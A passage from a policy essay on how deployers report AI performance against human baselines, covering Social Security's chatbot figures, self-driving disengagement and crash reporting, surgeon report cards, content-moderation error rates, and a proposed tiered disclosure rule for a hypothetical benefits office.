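Actual service did improve during the 2025 fiscal year. The average time on hold fell from 51 minutes in October to 19 in September, and the average wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. But it is unclear how much of this was due to automation. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to answer the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month. Jessica LaPointe, whose union represents field-office staff, told Government Executive (2025) that the gains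 came from "the infusion of staff, not technology". The inspector general credited both staff and technology. Attributing the whole improvement to software would overlook human work, as Presto's investors did when they didn't know about its off-site workers.

It is also unclear how many people the chatbot helped. The agency surveys callers who speak to an employee but not those who deal only with automation, so it can count a call as "served" without knowing whether the caller got an answer. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, made about 25 test calls, too few to estimate a failure rate, and found that the chatbot sometimes couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. Until April 2025 the agency also counted each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then an office address was counted twice.

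The Social Security Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its service had improved. The agency presented this as vindication in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The arithmetic was right, but the press release called the average speed of answer the "average wait time", which most callers would take to mean something else. An auditor who checks a deployer's figures should therefore also check that each figure's label describes what it measures.

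### Three different figures for 2024

At least three times in 2026, the agency compared its average speed of answer with that of fiscal year 2024, using a different figure for 2024 each time.

| Announcement | Figure given for 2024 | What that figure covers | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 42 minutes | The worst month, November 2023 | 6.6 minutes | 84% |
| August 2026 | 34 minutes | October 2023 to April 2024 | 0.6 minutes, July 2026 only | 98% |
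| October 2026 | 28 minutes | The full year | 5.6 minutes, the full year | 80% |

The first claim is in the Social Security Administration's *A Historic Year* (2026), and the second is in an anniversary press release from the agency (2026). Neither states that its 2024 figure covers only part of the year. The inspector general's audit shows that 42 minutes was the figure for the peak month, and a table of the agency's results shows that 34 minutes was the average for seven months. The third claim, reported in *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), compares one full year with another and is the fairest. An 80% reduction is impressive even with the doubts about callbacks, so the agency had little need for the other two claims.

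A baseline from a bad month also makes almost any new system look good. In January 2025, a new law affecting more than 3 million beneficiaries brought a surge of calls. The agency served 7.1 million callers that month, up from 4.6 million in October 2024, with slightly fewer employees, and the average speed of answer reached 29.7 minutes. By September 2025 it had fallen to 7.0 minutes, which was 76% below January but only 45% below October 2024, when the workload was closer to normal.

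Deployers can mislead without intending to if they compare their AI with an unusually bad period for their staff. An organisation is most likely to buy software when its staff can't cope, so its most recent human record will often come from a crisis. Some of the backlog would have cleared without the software. A fair baseline would cover at least a full year and show how many cases each employee handled.

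### Averages and good months

An overall improvement can conceal a group of people who are worse off. Suppose 10% of a benefits office's claimants need an interpreter. The clerks got 11% of this group's claims wrong and 5% of everyone else's, for an overall error rate of 5.6%. The software that replaced them gets 12% of the group's claims wrong and 2% of everyone else's, for an overall error rate of 3.0%. The office has cut its total errors, but the claimants who need an interpreter, who already had the worst service, now have slightly worse service.

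In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, Warren similarly complained that Social Security's chatbot made getting help by telephone "near impossible" for people who need a translator or a sign-language interpreter. The agency's averages can't be used to check her claim, because they don't separate those callers from everyone else.

A deployer can make random variation look like progress by choosing a good period to report. Suppose the benefits software's true error rate stays at 3.0% all year, and an auditor checks 500 of its decisions every month. By chance, the best month will typically show an error rate of about 1.8%. An office that published only that month could claim to have cut the clerks' errors by two-thirds, when the real reduction was less than half.

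Even an honest early result can change quickly. Tesla's first European figures, which zecar described, covered 10 April to 26 July 2026 and showed FSD to be 5.2 times safer than manual driving in Teslas. By early September, Tesla was reporting 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). The fall doesn't show that FSD got worse, since a few crashes can change the ratio a lot in a new market. Tesla deserves some credit for publishing the lower figure, since a company that stopped reporting after July could still be advertising the higher one.

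### What to ask for

A regulator could write a disclosure form that exposes each of these problems.

| What misleads | What the deployer should disclose |
|---|---|
| The system gets the easier cases | Case numbers and error rates by type of case, and the whole organisation's error rate before and after |
| The two sides count different events | One definition of the event, applied to both |
| One side has newer equipment | A second baseline of people using the same equipment with the system off |
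| A short window after a person takes over | Results for a short and a long window, and the number of takeovers |
| The worst failures leave no data | Failures known from complaints, insurance claims or police reports but missing from the system's records |
| A count with no exposure | Miles driven or cases handled |
| A new measure replaces the old one | Both measures for at least a year, and the reason for the change |
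| People who gave up don't count | The number of cases that ended without a result |
| Extra staff improve the figures | Hours worked by staff and contractors, before and after |
| An average hides a harmed group | Error rates for groups chosen before the switch |
| The baseline comes from a crisis | The dates of both periods, and cases per employee in each |
| Only good periods appear | Results for every period since launch, on a fixed schedule |

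Most of these items would take little work to provide, because a deployer that has calculated an error rate already knows the dates, definitions and number of cases behind it. Finding failures that left no data is harder, and so is measuring results for small groups. An office may have to combine several years of results to do the latter.

No form will cover every trick, but an auditor can also test a method on a case where the right answer is no difference. In the benefits office, she could treat the clerks' own decisions on simple claims as if software had made them, then compare them with the clerks' overall record. Errors would appear to fall from 5.6% to 2%, a 64% improvement, although nothing had changed. Tesla's original method would also fail this test, because it would show average drivers to be about three times safer than themselves.

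## What happened when reporting was made compulsory

Nobody has yet tried a disclosure form as full as the one above, but governments have made driverless-car companies, heart surgeons and social media platforms publish figures about their own performance. People learned things from some of those figures that they could not have learned otherwise, while other figures improved without the work getting better.

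### California's disengagement reports

A 2012 California law allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted testing rules in 2014. Every company with a testing permit had to report each year how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode and how often that mode had disengaged. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation after the technology failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately.

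The company's own people made both judgements behind this number. The test driver decided whether to take over, and the company decided afterwards whether safety had required it. A driver who took the wheel to get round a parked van might have been preventing a crash or only saving time. Even the department wasn't consistent about what counted. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the old rule's own wording is narrower.

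The reports gave both miles and disengagements, so anyone could work out how often disengagements happened. Google used this rate to show progress, saying that one type of disengagement had fallen from one every 785 miles in late 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later, according to Automotive Fleet. Campaigners used the rate too. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, Consumer Watchdog went through the reports company by company and noted that Delphi's cars had 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles.

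Journalists soon ranked the companies every year. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked above Waymo, with 18,050 miles per disengagement against 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles and had six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles and had 110. If Baidu's true rate had been the same as Waymo's, it would have had six or fewer disengagements over that distance about three times in ten.

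California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". That was good advice, but the department was publishing the same two numbers for every company, and the public had little other information.

A company could improve its ranking by choosing easier roads. Suppose its software disengages once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 500 miles in the city centre. If it drives half its test miles in each, it averages about 950 miles per disengagement. If it drives 90% of them in the suburbs, the average rises to about 3,450 with the same software.

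A company could also ask its test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Suppose its cars get into 100 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles, and five of these would end in a crash if nobody intervened. If the drivers take over every time, the company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and no crashes. If they take over only 20 times, it reports 5,000 miles per disengagement, but there is a crash if they misjudge even one of the five dangerous situations. Asking drivers to wait would therefore have improved a company's figure, whether or not any company did so.

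The reports could not include a human baseline for disengagements, because a person driving an ordinary car has no autonomous mode to switch off. A reader could learn that one company's cars disengaged less often than another's, but not whether either company's cars drove better than a person.

The disengagement reports also covered only testing, so companies did not have to report disengagements that happened while they carried paying passengers under a deployment permit. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The last disengagement reports, for the year to November 2025, covered just over 9 million test miles across all companies. For nearly half of those miles, the car had no driver on board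 to take over.

### What replaced them

California abolished the reports on 28 April 2026. The industry had asked for this, arguing that test drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons that have little to do with safety. The department agreed and wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies benefit from no longer reporting a figure that embarrassed some of them, but they were right about its weaknesses.

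The new rules require several figures instead. The table also shows how a company might improve each one without making its cars any safer.

| Measure | What counts | How the figure could improve anyway |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | The company classifies the takeover as precautionary |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Remote staff advise the car instead of driving it |
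| Hard braking | A test car brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | The company tests on slower streets or makes the car brake more gently |
| Crashes | The same crashes that federal rules cover | The company chooses easier roads |
| Miles travelled | All autonomous driving, in testing and deployment | There is little scope for this |

The measure of system failures is a narrower version of the disengagement measure, and it leaves the company to decide why the driver took over. Hard braking involves much less judgement. It counts when the car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, which the car's own sensors can record. The California DMV limited the measure to faster roads to avoid counting harmless braking, which might mislead the public.

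The new reports could leave out stops that most people would want to know about, because a car that waits for advice from remote staff and then drives away by itself doesn't count as immobilised. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A similar episode might add far fewer than 1,593 cases to the new reports.

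Companies must now report crashes and miles for commercial service as well as testing. The rules don't require them to compare their crash rates with the human rate on similar streets, but anyone can now do so using the reported data, which outsiders couldn't get before.

The rules gave companies 120 days to start reporting most of the new measures, so it is too early to know how well the rules work. They also may not last. The Teamsters union has threatened to sue, and Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

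### The federal crash reports

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order requires 106 companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

For driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive person at the wheel, the order covers crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems it also covers crashes in which a vehicle is towed, and many that only damage property. Companies have five days to report the serious crashes and until the middle of the next month to report the rest.

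Carmakers don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the crash totals aren't adjusted for either figure, and that carmakers differ in how they find out about crashes. Suppose two carmakers' driver-assistance systems are each involved in 100 crashes. One carmaker's cars report every crash automatically, while the other carmaker relies on customers to call and hears about 20. The first carmaker's system will appear five times as dangerous. If buyers chose cars by these totals, carmakers would have a reason to collect less information about their own crashes.

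In 2026 several organisations asked NHTSA to change the order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, pointed out that crash data without mileage are of limited use for comparison. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would leave the order unchanged for now. It described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not meant to support comparison scorecards. It said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and make it more burdensome, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

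This is a reasonable position for an agency that looks for defects. If three cars of the same model drive into parked fire engines, investigators should find out why, whether the fleet has driven a million miles or a billion. NHTSA says the reports on driver assistance have informed many investigations. But a passenger who wants to know whether a robotaxi is safer than a taxi needs the mileage, and she has no power to demand it. Waymo's comparison with human drivers was possible only because the company published its mileage.

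The burden of reporting is a weaker objection for driverless fleets than for driver assistance in privately owned cars. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that companies will file about 9,600 reports a year at two hours each, at a total cost of about $2.4 million, or around $22,000 per company. Robotaxi operators already know their mileage and have to report it to California every month, but some carmakers can't tell how far their customers drive with driver assistance on.

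The order has also become narrower. Since June 2025, companies haven't had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports criticised the change and argued that the government should strengthen the programme instead. The change also means that a later fall in reported crashes could come from the new rule rather than better software. NHTSA is aware of this problem and gave the difficulty of comparing trends as one reason for keeping the 30-second window.

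### What Tesla blacked out

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of driverless cars that withheld every description, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla released all 17 in May 2026, so the critics who had compared its robotaxis with human drivers earlier that year had to do so without the descriptions.

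Most of the crashes turned out not to be the software's fault, so the secrecy had probably hurt Tesla's reputation more than it helped. But the descriptions also showed that people had been driving two of the cars remotely. In July 2025 a car in Austin wouldn't move forward, and a remote operator took control and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. A reader who saw only a count of robotaxi crashes would have blamed the software for both. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla has since disclosed a third such crash, in Houston, and for the first time entered a remote driver in the form's standard field.

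Tesla still withholds details of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems. In October 2025 two of its cars stopped in moving traffic on motorways in Florida and Arizona, and other vehicles hit them. Both Tesla drivers died. The company's reports show that driver assistance was on and the cars were stationary, but Tesla blacked out all three fields it is allowed to (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*), so the public can't tell from the reports whether the software or the driver stopped each car.

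In the letter that Senator Markey's office published, the two senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla do this. NHTSA can read the full reports, but it says the law forbids it to release information that a company has properly claimed as confidential unless NHTSA's chief counsel rejects the claim. It says it will keep reviewing such claims. The software version could conceivably be a trade secret, but it is harder to see how the fact that a car stopped in the middle of a motorway could be one.

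### Surgeons' death rates

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990, and Pennsylvania followed soon after. Both states named hospitals and individual surgeons in their report cards and adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

The adjustment could use only what was in the records, but a surgeon can see more. Suppose she has 100 patients who look similar on paper. Ninety have a 1% chance of dying in surgery. The other ten are frail, with a 15% chance of dying if she operates and 30% if nobody does. If she operates on all of them, she can expect 2.4 deaths, a rate of 2.4%. If she refuses the frail ten, her rate falls to 1.0%, but expected deaths among the 100 rise to 3.9.

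Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania's heart specialists for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, and 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested how report cards affected patients. Using records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, they compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that had no report cards. If they had studied only surgery patients, results would have seemed to improve when surgeons refused the sickest people. So they also followed everyone hospitalized with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack.

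After the report cards were introduced, bypasses in the two states went to healthier patients than they otherwise would have, judging by how much hospital care the patients had needed in the previous year. Hospitals also performed more bypasses, and patients were better matched to hospitals. But overall, costs rose and heart attack patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

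Later research was more favourable. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) found that New York hospitals the state identified in the 1990s as having unusually high death rates lost some of their healthier patients to competitors, and that their adjusted death rates then improved. *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that patients who used the latest report to choose a top-performing surgeon or hospital were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. The surgeons with the worst results were also much more likely to stop practising.

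In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) estimated that surgeons in Pennsylvania improved about four times as much in response to learning how they compared with their colleagues as they did in response to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. Software has no professional pride to motivate it. A deployer's managers might react as the surgeons did, but they would be reading about a product they bought rather than their own skill.

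These findings and the earlier ones can both be true. A hospital can get better at surgery while its surgeons turn more patients away, and a study that counts deaths only among patients who had the operation will miss deaths among those who didn't. The long-run balance of benefit and harm is uncertain, but the harm Dranove and colleagues found was serious enough that no one should copy the report cards without guarding against it.

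### Error rates for content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to publish how often their AI gets decisions wrong. Online platforms use software to find and remove illegal or prohibited posts, a job that human moderators also do. Article 15 requires platforms above a certain size to regularly publish indicators of this software's accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

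The Act doesn't require platforms to report a matching error rate for human moderators. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must say how many people moderate content in each language and what qualifications and training they have. A user can therefore learn how many people moderate Finnish content and how accurate the software is in Finnish, but not which of the two is more likely to judge her post correctly.

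A platform can also define its error rate generously. Suppose its software removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 2%, the share of all removals that it reversed, or 40%, the share of appeals that succeeded. The lower rate counts every removal that nobody appealed as correct, while the higher rate covers only the removals that users chose to contest. Neither includes harmful posts that the software left up.

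The European Commission tried to make the reports easier to compare by introducing standard templates. Platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025, and the first reports in the new format were due in early 2026. A common format helps readers find the figures, but a platform that relies on appeals still measures something different from one that audits a random sample. An audit would also make it little extra work to produce a human baseline, because the same reviewers could check a sample of human decisions.

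### Who controls the calculation

Test drivers could avoid a disengagement by leaving the system on. Surgeons couldn't hide a death, but they could choose whom to operate on. So measuring an objective outcome isn't enough to prevent gaming if the organisation also chooses which cases to include. The remedy is to count everyone who needed the service, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients.

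It also helps if someone outside the company records the event. NHTSA checks companies' crash reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, which makes it risky to leave out a serious crash. Nobody outside the company could check a disengagement this way. California has shown that dishonest reporting can have consequences. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The state revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

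Some useful figures can always be manipulated, but a second figure can reveal the manipulation. A company that made its cars brake more gently to improve its hard-braking record would probably hit more things, and this would show up in the crashes per mile reported under California's new rules. New York could have published the number of severely ill patients each hospital turned away. The disengagement reports had no such second figure for commercial driving, and for most of their history they were the figure that newspapers printed.

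## Who should receive the figures?

Newspapers could do little with California's disengagement reports except rank the companies, but an official who could question a company about its test routes might have learned something from the same numbers. A disclosure rule must therefore specify who gets which figures. In the invented benefits office, the possible recipients are the public, the claimant, the clerks' union, and a regulator or auditor.

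### What each audience can do

Voters, journalists and legislators can press an office to change, as a congressman did in Michigan. But the public can't open the files and has to trust the office's definitions, so it needs a few figures that mean the same thing every year.

Benefits agencies already use software for tasks ranging from data entry to deciding who is eligible (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025, *Humans in the Loop*). *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes fraud-detection systems that wrongly accused thousands of people, who could not see how the systems worked. A claimant in that position has one decision to challenge before a deadline, so she needs to know what the office held against her and how to contest it. She can't learn either from the average performance of last year's clerks.

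Workers' representatives know the job, so they can often tell when a comparison is wrong, as the union at Commonwealth Bank of Australia did. A union also has jobs to protect, so it has reason both to look for flaws and to exaggerate them.

An auditor can demand the raw records, reassess a sample of claims and protect confidential information. A regulator can also order changes. But both are likely to arrive late, and neither can visit every office.

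People in different roles also rate current disclosure differently. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI tools. Only 28% of ordinary users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build the tools and 49% of policymakers. The survey didn't cover decisions about benefits, and only 56 policymakers took part, but it is a reason to doubt that one document can serve everyone.

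### How people react to being told

An office may lose some trust by disclosing that it uses AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, managers, investment funds and others. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann think the main reason is that people see AI-assisted work as less legitimate. Their plain-language account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, adds that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

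These experiments tested the effect of disclosing that AI was used, but did not show people how well the AI worked compared with a person. Trust fell less among people who thought AI was accurate, so good figures might reduce the loss, but the experiments don't establish that.

Other studies of disclosure have less uniform results. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews them and reports similar losses of trust in news but mixed effects in advertising. It notes that all of this evidence comes from American, Dutch and British samples. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed, while both short and detailed versions made readers check sources more. This gives some support for a short notice with the detail elsewhere, although the sample was small.

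A different worry is that people will abandon a good system once they see its mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, or how many airline passengers left each American state. Some participants first watched a statistical model make a series of forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

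People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and almost twice as large in the airline task. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. This was true even of people who had seen it beat the human, although in one of the four experiments that tested this, the difference for that group could have been due to chance.

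The participants watched the model miss one forecast after another and were not shown error rates for the model and the human, which limits this result as an argument against publication. Without published rates, the public learns about a benefits system in much the same way, from news stories about individual mistakes. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) point out in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* that participants who had not watched the model tended to prefer it. They also discuss experiments on medical AI that gave people accuracy figures for both the AI and the human provider. Patients resisted the AI when it was only as accurate as the provider, but embraced it when they learned that it was more accurate.

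Newer work also finds this aversion and suggests what it depends on. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public both rejected correct advice from an algorithm about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told people that a college admissions test had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. People who understood that humans normally did this job rated the mistake's seriousness at 5.0 out of 6 if an algorithm had made it and 4.2 if an officer had. The ratings were 4.9 and 4.6 when people understood that algorithms normally did it. An office that has just replaced its clerks will therefore publish its first figures when readers are likely to be least forgiving of software.

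*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) is the study closest to the benefits office. The researchers asked participants whether they preferred public servants or AI systems that decided claims faster but wrongly rejected more people. On average, American participants would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British participants about 5. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the staff, British participants still slightly preferred the staff, scoring 45 on a scale where 50 was neutral.

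Current claimants were about 6 points less willing than other people to let AI decide, in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A legislature that relied on general polling might therefore misjudge what claimants should know or how many mistakes they would tolerate. Dong and colleagues never offered a system that made fewer mistakes than the staff, so their results don't show how claimants would react to 3.0% beside 5.6%.

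Bad figures can also affect other offices. In 13 studies covering benefits and other government services, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people who learned of one algorithm's failure expected other algorithms to fail too, and that they generalised less from one person's failure to other people. The researchers warn that this can put people off applying for public services. Someone entitled to disability support might not claim it because she has read about a different agency's software. Publication carries this risk, but secrecy would only postpone the harm until a journalist or a court found the problem. The office can reduce the risk by naming the system, explaining which claims it decides, and telling people how to reach a member of staff.

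### What to tell patients

Medicine has a more specific dispute about disclosure, because doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before treating her. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Glenn Cohen (2020) argued that US law generally doesn't make doctors liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped them reach a recommendation. He thought doctors might have a duty to tell patients in some cases, such as when a patient asks, or when a hospital uses AI to save money rather than to improve care. A hospital that replaces radiologists to cut its wage bill would come close to the last case.

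Mello and colleagues (2025) start from ethics rather than liability. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, they make the obligation depend on how much harm a tool could do and whether the patient could act on the information. A panel of AI experts supported disclosure more strongly, though for business in general. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust*, 84% of them agreed that companies should have to tell customers when their products use AI, and one singled out health care as a field where informed consent was crucial.

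Both sides of this dispute mostly discuss whether to disclose that AI was involved. Disclosing its performance matters too, because a patient who is told only that software will read her scan may make a worse choice than one who is told nothing. The hypothetical mammography software found more cancers than the radiologists but also recalled more healthy women. If a woman is told only that software will read her scan and asks for a radiologist instead, she gives up a better chance of having a cancer found. With the figures for both, she can decide whether that chance is worth the extra risk of a false alarm.

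A patient who expects a radiologist has some idea of what she is getting, and replacing him with software changes that without her knowledge. This is a reason to give her the figures, although doctors rarely tell patients their own error rates and a rule for software alone could fairly be called a double standard. The stronger objection to telling patients is that many have no alternative. If a hospital sends every scan to the software, the comparison can't help patients choose between readers, and the hospital should give it to the public and its regulator. Patients would still need to know how to get a second opinion.

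### What suppliers leave out

A regulator might hope to get the figures from the companies that sell AI to public bodies. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what such companies disclose in practice. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to answer 23 open-ended questions about their systems in a "FactSheet". The researchers interviewed 19 people at suppliers and public agencies and analysed 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

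Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks on that. But 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier that gave a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing what the test contained. None of the reported evaluations used a publicly available dataset. When asked about performance, some suppliers cited business benefits instead, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time.

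The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable register, so suppliers treated them partly as advertisements. Suppliers also worried that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests, and smaller firms without legal departments worried most. Many suppliers had built their products on another company's model and didn't have the information agencies wanted.

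Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation but can't support a technical evaluation by itself. They recommend adding independent audits, trials or direct testing. They suspect that compulsory self-reports would have similar weaknesses, at least where the questions are open-ended. But their evidence comes from a voluntary scheme, and the 39 FactSheets they studied may not be typical of a programme with hundreds of suppliers. A law could also require a defined number instead of a description, which would make an empty answer obvious.

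Suppliers don't have the clerks' error rate, so the study is better evidence of how organisations answer when they choose their own measures and nobody checks. A benefits office would also be tempted to advertise.

### Trade secrets, staff privacy and lawsuits

An error rate reveals nothing about a supplier's methods, though confidentiality is the objection that suppliers raise most readily. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wouldn't disclose its methods because "that's our edge", but a competitor who learns that the benefits software is wrong 3.0% of the time is no closer to copying it. If the figure is bad, the supplier may lose sales, which is how competition should work. If the supplier's contract forbids the office to publish test results, a statutory duty could override that clause.

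Withholding some of the detail is easier to justify. Suppose an audit shows that the software approves nearly every false claim from people who say they are self-employed. Publishing that would show fraudsters what to write on the form. The office should give the full breakdown to the auditor, who can decide when it is safe to release. Leaving that decision to the office invites the kind of blanket redaction that Tesla used in its crash reports.

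Publishing human error rates can harm the reputations of individual clerks, a risk that publishing the software's error rate doesn't carry. An average for 50 clerks doesn't identify anyone. But if two clerks handle the same number of claims and the office reports a joint error rate of 4%, a clerk who knows her own rate is 2% can work out that her colleague's is 6%. Figures for larger groups can also reveal one person's record. If an office reports 60 errors in 1,200 audited decisions by 12 clerks, then publishes 50 errors in 1,100 for the 11 who stayed, any reader can work out that the clerk who left made 10 errors in 100.

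The office can avoid this by publishing only pooled results, setting a minimum group size, and not issuing overlapping figures. The comparison doesn't require anyone's personal record because, unlike the surgeons' report cards, it is meant to judge a change of system. The law could also bar the employer from using the baseline audit to discipline staff. Otherwise, clerks who expected to lose their jobs because of the audit might avoid difficult claims during it, which would make the baseline wrong.

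Lawyers may advise an office not to record a figure that a claimant could use in court. A modest error rate proves little about any one claim, since a system that is wrong 3.0% of the time is right about most people who sue. An error rate like Michigan's 85% would be much more damaging, and it should be. Offices now benefit from not knowing their error rates, and a duty to measure them would also remove that advantage, at least for offices that obey it.

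A legislature that wanted offices to be more candid could stop claimants from using the auditor's working papers in lawsuits, while leaving them free to use the published rates and their own files. Even this narrow protection could hurt people bringing a joint claim, as in Michigan, who might need those papers to show that the office knew about a fault. It would be reasonable to let a judge release the papers in such cases, though some offices would then be less candid.

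### A tiered rule for the benefits office

The office should publish the comparison on the public page once a year. The page would show the clerks' error rate of 5.6% and the software's 3.0%, the whole office's error rate before and after it adopted the software, results by broad type of claim, and the number of people wrongly refused and wrongly paid. It would also give the dates, the staff hours and the name of whoever checked the decisions. Most readers will look only at the top line, so that line should show the whole office's rates, which the office can't improve just by giving the software easy claims.

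The decision letter should contain less. It would tell the claimant that software decided her claim, give the reasons, and explain how to get a person to review it and by when. Some experts on the MIT Sloan panel warned that notices can become so long that nobody reads them, so one figure is probably enough. The most useful one is the share of refusals that turn out to be wrong.

The share of refusals that are wrong can be very different from the overall error rate. Suppose the software refuses 20,000 claims a year, and 2,500 of its 3,000 mistakes are wrongful refusals. One refusal in eight is then wrong, although the overall error rate is 3.0%. If clerks had handled the same claims, wrongly refusing 2,000 and wrongly paying 3,600, about 12% of their refusals would also have been wrong. The one-in-eight figure helps a claimant decide whether to challenge a refusal, but the comparison with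 clerks doesn't, because she would have had almost as much reason to challenge a clerk's decision.

The office can estimate that figure by having someone independent check about 600 randomly chosen refusals. The estimate would normally be within three percentage points of the true figure. The office might worry that every refused claimant would then ask for a review. If all 20,000 did, the reviews would take about four full-time staff, at 20 minutes each, and could find 2,500 wrongful refusals.

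Claimants' right to a review matters more here than persuading them to accept AI. In the British part of their study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that claimants could seek redress, and this made no significant difference to whether they accepted AI. But control over the result can affect whether people use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of a model whose average error they knew. Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them significantly more willing to use it, while showing them how it worked did not. Predicting rentals for a small bonus is very different from losing an income, so this is only a hint that claimants would value a way to correct the result more than an explanation of how the software works.

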